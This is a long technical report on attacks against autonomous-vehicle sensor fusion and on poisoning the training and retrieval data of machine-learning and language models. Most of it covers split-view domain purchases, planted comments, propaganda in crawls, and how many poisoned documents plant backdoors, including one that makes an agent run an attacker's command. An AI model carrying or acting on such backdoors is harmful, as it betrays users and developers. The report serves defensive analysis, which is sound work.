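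The physical demonstration was more limited. With an older VLP-16 LiDAR, the team moved a cluster of false points towards and away from a real car, and repeated the experiment while that car was moving. The attacking device and the victim's LiDAR stayed still throughout. Sato and colleagues later showed that an attacker can aim at a LiDAR on a moving car, but they did not test the frustum attack.

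### FusionRipper and the vehicle's own position

Fusion also protects the vehicle's estimate of its own position, usually with a method called a Kalman filter. The filter first predicts a position x from the vehicle's earlier movement. When a sensor reports a position z, the new estimate is

x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

in the simplest, one-dimensional case. P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the sensor reading, both expressed as variances. A sensor has more influence when the filter is unsure of its own prediction. Many systems also discard a reading as an outlier if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.84.

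A period of uncertainty helps an attacker because it makes the outlier test more lenient and gives the false reading more weight. Suppose the satellite reading has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the largest false offset that passes the test is about 44 centimetres, and it moves the estimate by 9 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation rises to 40 centimetres, the attacker can use an offset of 88 centimetres and move the estimate by 70 centimetres.

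Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied this weakness in Apollo's positioning software, which combines satellite positioning, LiDAR and motion sensors. They searched for the most damaging sequence of false satellite positions in each ten-second window of a recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, even that sequence moved the estimated position by less than 0.895 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road. LiDAR readings arrived five times as often as satellite readings and kept correcting the error.

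In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew beyond two metres. The estimate moved so far from the LiDAR position that the filter began to discard the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. The team calls this a take-over, because the false satellite signal then dominates the estimate. Take-overs occurred when noise or matching errors had increased the filter's uncertainty. In artificial data without such noise, the error stayed below eight centimetres.

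The FusionRipper attack is designed to find and exploit these periods. The attacker follows the victim and at first sends a small, constant false offset. If the victim starts to drift in its lane, the attacker infers that the filter is vulnerable and increases the offset rapidly. The vehicle steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, so a false report that it is too far right sends it left.

Given two minutes, the attack moved the estimate far enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the best attack settings for each recording, which differed across all six. With a method for finding settings in advance, the average rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. An attacker would be more likely to get close to these lower rates, if the radio part of the attack worked.

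The team tested the fusion software by inserting false positions into recordings, not by sending radio signals to a moving vehicle. A real attacker would have to spoof the receiver while following the vehicle and measuring its position accurately. For five of the recordings, the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions because no suitable map was available. This should have made the attack harder, so it does not explain the high success rates.

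Less accurate positioning software did even worse. Random false positions pushed the estimate off the road in more than 95% of attempts against two Kalman filter programs designed for general robotics, compared with 3.7% for Apollo. The delivery company should therefore ask which fusion program its vehicle uses and how uncertain that program becomes on real routes.

A position error can matter even if it doesn't take a vehicle off the road. Zhang, Luo and colleagues added an error of less than one metre to a vehicle's own position in recorded data. This shifted the apparent paths of the surrounding vehicles, and the prediction software wrongly forecast that one of them would accelerate towards the vehicle.

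### False readings that agree

If an attacker makes two sensors report the same false object, a fusion system can't reject it by checking whether the sensors disagree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared image for the camera while injecting a matching group of LiDAR points. The attacker would have to estimate how the vehicle's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, align the two signals in space, and deliver them within the same fusion cycle, typically within tens of milliseconds.

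Khan and Hasan inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians, with matching LiDAR points, into 400 recorded scenes instead of building this equipment. They placed these phantom objects 20 to 40 metres from the vehicle. The detection software reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

Khan and Hasan's study is weak evidence that agreement between the sensors caused the result, because it reports no comparison in which only the LiDAR data changed. It used the PointPillars detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as using LiDAR alone. Khan and Hasan describe attaching image information to the LiDAR points before detection, but the false points might have produced the same result without it. A more informative test would compare the effects of altering only the camera data, only the LiDAR data, both in the same place, and both in different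 places.

The principle behind the attack still holds, and it also applies to two sensors of the same kind. If both accept the same false signal, the second adds little protection, even if it comes from a different manufacturer.

### Readings from different moments

Fusion software has to combine readings taken at nearly the same time, and it usually pairs them by timestamp. A wrong timestamp can join a current camera picture to an old LiDAR scan, producing a scene that never existed even if every reading is genuine.

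In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) measured how delayed sensor data affected two fusion models. They used average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing them accurately. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut one model's score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 and the other's from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying the camera by one frame had almost no effect on the first model and lowered the second's score by about 7%. Both models evidently relied mainly on LiDAR to locate cars, so the camera provided little protection against delayed LiDAR data.

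The scores overstate how often cars went completely undetected. At ten scans per second, a car approaching at 20 metres per second moves two metres between scans. A detector that finds the car in the previous scan will place it two metres from its current position, which may count as a miss. The detector has still found the car, though a two-metre error can be serious at a junction.

The team also ran the attack on a network of four computers that replayed recorded sensor data. One computer took over as the network's master clock and disrupted the other computers' timestamps. In a separate simulation with Autoware, an attacker repeatedly sent old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. In one case the simulated vehicle hit an oncoming truck, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

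Shahriar and colleagues did not try the attack on a real vehicle. It requires access to the vehicle's internal network, so someone with only a roadside laser could not carry it out this way. Ordinary network security, with signed timestamps and sequence numbers, should be the first defence.

Outsiders may be able to cause delays by other means. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite attacks that slow a detection model, in some cases by more than eight seconds, by giving it unusually demanding input. When the researchers delayed the LiDAR by one second in recorded data, the fusion model missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. The delivery vehicle should therefore check how old each result is when the planner receives it, and slow down if the data are too old.

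### Driving systems built as one network

The survey excludes end-to-end driving systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. These systems may have no separate list of detected objects to inspect, so a tester cannot apply the graph to them step by step. The tester has to falsify the input and observe how the whole vehicle drives.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this with two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. They disturbed only the camera images and left LiDAR and the other sensors unchanged. One disturbance imitated blur caused by sound, another imitated coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third digitally added ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the driving system's internals and could not send it test queries. The driving score fell by 99%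 in the worst case, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A vehicle that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and one car scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30. A vehicle that stops almost immediately scores close to zero, so a 99% fall in the score doesn't necessarily mean a crash. On the study's single simulated route of 1,130 metres, working LiDAR did not reliably compensate for bad camera images in these two systems, but this result can't be used to estimate how often a real vehicle would crash.

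*UniAda* (2026) tested three other end-to-end systems by adding one barely visible pattern to many different camera images. The pattern, designed to disturb steering and acceleration together, increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method, depending on the system. A sustained error of that size could take a vehicle out of its lane, but an attacker would first need a way to put the pattern into the camera's images. A more useful test for a delivery vehicle with an end-to-end system would be to create the disturbance physically on a closed track and record the vehicle's path with and without it.

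## Checking how false records can enter training data

To poison a model, an attacker has to get false records into the developer's dataset and past its filters. Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can do this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could, and found that the answer depends on how the publisher collects and distributes the dataset.

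### Lists, snapshots and crawls

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a label or caption for each. LAION-5B, for example, lists the addresses of five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other reasons to publish only a list. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the publisher first looked at them. In the meantime, whoever controls an address can change the content there.

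A snapshot is a copy of changing content, taken at one time and used as a fixed dataset. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. Anyone can edit an article, and a false edit made just before the copying process reaches that article stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

In a broad crawl, a program follows links across the web and saves what it finds. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which searched the archive for state propaganda, reports that each release contains about two billion pages. The saved pages don't change after release, but usually nobody has inspected them before the crawler arrives. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted earlier copy to compare them with and no editor to remove false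 ones. Site owners and anyone else who can post on a site can change its pages before each crawl.

The developer of a language model may use all of these sources. The delivery company keeps its fleet recordings on its own computers, so an outsider can't change them later. If the company also trains its camera software on images from a public list of web addresses, it has to consider who owns those addresses now.

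### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, the publisher of a list of web addresses and a later user see different content at the same address. Suppose a list pairs the caption "stop sign" with the address of a stop sign photograph on a garage's website. The garage closes and lets its domain name expire, and a stranger buys it. The stranger can now serve any picture at the old address, and a model trained on a new download learns to connect the caption with that picture.

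The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list, but they can buy domains whose captions already suit the attack. They don't need to know when anyone will download the list, because every download after the purchase will include their picture.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could control this way. The three oldest contain faces with names, and the other seven contain images with captions. The last two columns of the table below give minimum values.

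| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Not given |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
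| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

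An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for 60 dollars. To test whether a small share is enough to mislead a model, researchers chose ten images and, for each one, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset. A model trained on the altered copy gave six of the ten chosen images the intended wrong label.

The attack works only on people who download the listed images after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request, and logged the requests. They counted a download when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and little else. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the period as six months in one passage and twelve in another, so the total is more reliable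 than any rate calculated from it.

The team also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In CC-3M, it compared how the images looked and found one such domain, where a speculator was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, it found about 183 million changed images, but none of the few thousand domains it examined appeared malicious. The team would probably have noticed a large attack on either dataset but could have missed a small one, since its CC-3M search covered only domains with more than ten images.

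After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let users detect a changed image. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but nearly all the software used to download those two datasets ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Anyone who trains on a list should find out when the images were downloaded and whether the software checked the hashes.

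Split-view poisoning is less useful against a language model trained on Common Crawl, because buying a domain can affect only later crawls, not pages the archive has already saved.

### Whether a public comment reaches a training set

An attacker doesn't have to own a website to put text on it, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

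P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the earlier stages. To estimate the first probability, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.

They then replaced real comments in saved pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran software that extracts the readable text from a page. The extracted text still contained the planted comment in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Simple rules on features like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality score let through 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

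| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 134 |

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The filters remove most pages, but planted comments are only slightly more likely to fail than real ones, which passed 7.2% of the time. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a well-written article can help a false comment beneath it pass.

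Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the two percentages measure different things. The 0.13% is the share of crawled pages on which an attacker would succeed after trying every page, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that remain after filtering. In a crawl of two billion pages, trying every page would mean posting about 68 million comments. The comparison shows that comments give attackers more opportunity than Wikipedia does, but no attacker is likely to use all of it.

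A small attack is more realistic. In the largest study of data poisoning to date, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per crawled page, an attacker would need to target about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer than 186,000 times.

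The researchers simulated the injections by posting comments only on websites they had set up on their own computers, to avoid harming real sites. A real attacker would also face spam filters, moderators and login requirements, which the 3.4% figure does not account for. In a separate count by the same team, only 23% of pages with a comment system accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they were otherwise typical, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The estimate could be higher or lower for a developer with different filters.

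Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the team tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. Rewriting thus removes random strings much more reliably than fluent falsehoods. Developers worried about comments could remove them before filtering, but this would also remove useful discussions.

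### Why advertisements don't work

Common Crawl does not capture automatically placed advertisements, so buying them is not an easy way to insert false records, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites. The website sends a page with an empty space and a script, which the visitor's browser runs to fetch the advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so the space stays empty in its copy. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements.

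They also loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the advertisements then appeared, but about three quarters of the slots were in separate frames, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page for security, so the crawler couldn't read the text inside them. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but all of it was automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it. This finding doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers put directly into the page.

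### Deliberate campaigns

In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a project that tries to damage language models through their training data. It supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages, and AI companies' crawlers that follow the links collect code containing logic errors and other bugs. Futurism quotes the project's aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reports a source's claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

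Poison Fountain relies on volunteer site owners, so it doesn't have to get past comment moderation, but its code still has to pass the developers' filters. Bugs that look like ordinary mistakes may be hard to filter out, though a developer who identifies the source of the links can block it. Futurism describes the project's adoption and the companies' ability to remove the data as open questions, so the launch is evidence that the project intends to do damage, not that it has done any.

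There is better evidence that state propaganda reaches the archives developers take their data from. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. The network's share could be much larger among pages on a subject that few other sites cover, or in a language that few others use.

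The way a web page loads its text can determine whether such a campaign works. DFRLab also searched the archive for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Many of the archived pages contained no article text because they load it with a script, as advertisements do. Press releases on the same network did not use a script, and the archive saved them in full.

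Developers can remove known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. However, *SWARM* (2026), a study of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda narratives because many were on mainstream sites.

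### False pages read at answer time

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a web page without having learned it in training. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a nonexistent championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking.

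The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up rather than learning it in training, although Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presented this as an example of poisoned training data. Developers do not normally collect a page, filter it, train a model on it and release the model within a day. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched during the interview for another of Germain's inventions, traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's summary brought up his website.

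This is data spoofing during use, and its success depends on what the search finds. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the false page had little competition. Another reporter then published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but it failed, mainly because other pages had already repeated Germain's story, he thinks. The original hoax did not work on Anthropic's Claude.

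Reports on state propaganda also sometimes confuse the two routes. Meduza (2025) ran a story on the Pravda network under a headline about training data, but the story quotes NewsGuard, which had audited the chatbots, describing an attack on their "retrieved data".

Activists who target training data may affect search answers first. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to false posts from a Reddit group that wants AI models to absorb misinformation, and partly to the AI wrongly connecting several sources. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

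A developer who finds a false answer can check which route it took:

1. Compare the date of the false page with the date of the model's latest training data. A model can't have learned a page that did not yet exist.
2. Ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, the model was probably reading it from a page.
3. If it remains, look for the claim in the training data. The model may have learned it there, or may have made it up.
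4. Block the page and ask again with search turned on, allowing for stored copies and other sites that repeat the claim.

The repair depends on whether the model reads a false page while answering or learned from it in training. Blocking the page stops the model from reading it, but has no effect on anything the model learned in training. The same page can cause both problems, since a page that a chatbot reads today may be in next month's crawl for training data.

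### Effects on deployed models

Outsiders have difficulty showing that planted text has changed a commercial model, because most developers don't publish their training data. DFRLab tested for this indirectly using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. The researchers gave it the opening of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

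This is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model treats the article as true or would repeat its claims when asked about Ukraine. The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

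The test can't yet measure the effect of the Pravda network because Llama's training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. DFRLab says the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, but a count of archived pages can't establish that.

Controlled experiments show that planted opinions can influence a model. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. After further training to follow instructions, the same model preferred it only 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The chatbots people use have had this further training, so testing a model without it can exaggerate what users would see. But these models had at most 1.3 billion parameters,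 which is tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

The best evidence about commercial models concerns state media, most of which governments produce for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Models were also more favourable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this second result is a correlation, but they conclude from six studies together that government control of the media influences models through the models' training data.

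The influence is likely to be greatest where there is little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur data in FineWeb, a large public dataset made from web crawls. The same scarcity of other text would help someone planting false pages, though biased reporting from a government's own newspaper is not itself data spoofing, since the newspaper is what it appears to be.

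The commercial models in the audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models completed phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates, so developers probably haven't since removed such material from their training data. However, a model that can complete a phrase won't necessarily give answers that support it.

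## Estimating how much false training data is enough

How much false data an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want to plant. In one large experiment, 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in every model size tested. In a later experiment with a more dangerous backdoor, 250 documents had no measurable effect. It also matters whether success depends on the number of false records or their share of the data, because adding clean data lowers the share but not the number.

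### How a model learns a rare pattern

In each training step, software uses a batch of examples to adjust the weights θ:

θ_new = θ − η × (average of ∇ℓ_i over the batch)

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss on example i fastest, and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a made-up word appears in 250 of a model's many millions of training documents, always just before gibberish. Training on each of these documents adjusts the model's weights towards producing gibberish after that word. No clean document contains the word, so training on clean documents doesn't directly reverse this change. It can still weaken the link between the word and gibberish, because the same weights affect many different outputs.

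If a false claim is about a common subject, more of the training data contradicts it. If a few hundred pages call Marseille the capital of France, the model also trains on a huge number of pages that give Paris as the capital.

Large networks can also memorise poisoned examples with little loss of performance on normal inputs, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

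### Four kinds of effect

Poisoning can cause general damage, targeted errors, backdoors or a shifted belief. A shifted belief changes what a model tends to say about a subject and needs no trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) gives the example of a medical model that learns from planted texts that a useless compound cures cancer.

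For general damage, the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different amounts of corruption and measured their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 20 means that the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

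Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the clean data grow tenfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, ε falls to about a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of about 10^a, provided that C and a don't change. More clean data therefore helps against general damage.

### The 250-document experiments

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether more clean data also protects against a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the standard amount of data, 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount,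 which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each setup three times with different random settings.

Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured the effect by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

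The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each model's training, after it had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoned share of

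420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The share was 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, about 22 times as high. If the share had determined success, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size tested. The team tried no numbers in between, so the exact threshold could differ by size. One model might have needed 120 documents and another 240.

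### Switching languages and fading

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, rather than on their share of the data.

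However, the attack sometimes needed more than 250 examples. In one test, which used batches containing only poisoned examples, it became reliable after four such batches, or about 4,100 examples. Packing the examples together probably raised the number. In other tests, the attack also needed more examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate updates to the model. A real attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the training data, which would avoid this problem.

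When the team continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how the team had spread the poisoned examples, but the team had too few cases to explain why. Training Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success almost to zero. This method corrected exactly the behaviour the team had planted, but a developer facing a real attack would not usually know what to correct.

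### Thresholds in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so an attacker may need only a few dozen poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

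They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The team fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a dataset 100 times as large, with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The team warns that other formulas could fit the results too, so this one is better for seeing the weak effect of n than for predicting exact thresholds.

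Training settings had a much larger effect. With the dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of false examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Later studies by other researchers found very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make Qwen3-4B, an open model, secretly call a software tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Attempts commonly reached that rate from about 1,000 examples. This supports measuring poisoning by the number of examples instead of their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 23 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters,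 and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

Larger models are not always easier to poison. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), ordinary triggers worked reliably only in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). They were much less effective in larger models unless the attacker optimised them.

The share of false data may also matter more when the attacker poisons people's ratings of answers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests.

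### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make an attack work. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

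In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list. Training can therefore link German to the task instead of the name, and the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence of the German instruction, so training links German to the name.

The researchers describe this with a simple regression model. The fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

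L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned examples except for the trigger and the planted behaviour. The constants a and c represent resistance to changing the original model. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The team chose these constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not strong evidence for the formula.

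The attack still needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, however many clean ones the team added. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the effect disappeared. When the poisoned share was very low, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. They tested this only in fine-tuning and in a small image classifier, so it may not happen when a developer trains a large language model from scratch. It is still a reason not to judge a suspicious dataset by training on it alone, because the backdoor may appear only when the dataset is mixed with ordinary data.

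### A thousand altered images

In the LAION-400M experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the 1,000 altered images for each target made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack produced the intended wrong label in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Earlier experiments had used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker change the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain can't do.

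The team reports results only for 1,000 altered images, so fewer might have been enough. Training also went through the dataset 32 times, which gave each altered image 32 chances to affect the weights. A developer who trains on the data only once might be harder to attack with the same number of images.

### Shifting a preference

In their experiments with text favouring one company over a rival, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then gave each model pairs of new statements, identical except for swapped company names, and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's chosen company.

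The amount of poison was set as a share of the data, so the larger models trained on more poisoned text. The table below converts the shares into tokens. Its last two columns give the change in preference, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Change before instruction tuning | Change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
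| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), the small and large models changed by similar amounts when they had trained on similar amounts of poisoned text, even though its share of their training data differed tenfold. This suggests that for beliefs, too, the amount of poisoned text may matter more than its share, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

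Instruction tuning with clean data removed more of the effect in the larger models, but the experiments don't explain why. At the highest poisoned share, 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, the largest model's preference returned to that of a clean model.

### A backdoor that runs commands

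Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

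With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the tokens, the backdoor survived all later training. When the trigger was a phrase that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. A single attempt produced it about 51% of the time. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 10.5% of requests.

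The attack worked much less often with fewer documents. For the rare trigger in the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The team ran each of these tests only once, so the slightly higher rate with 2,500 documents is probably noise. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes.

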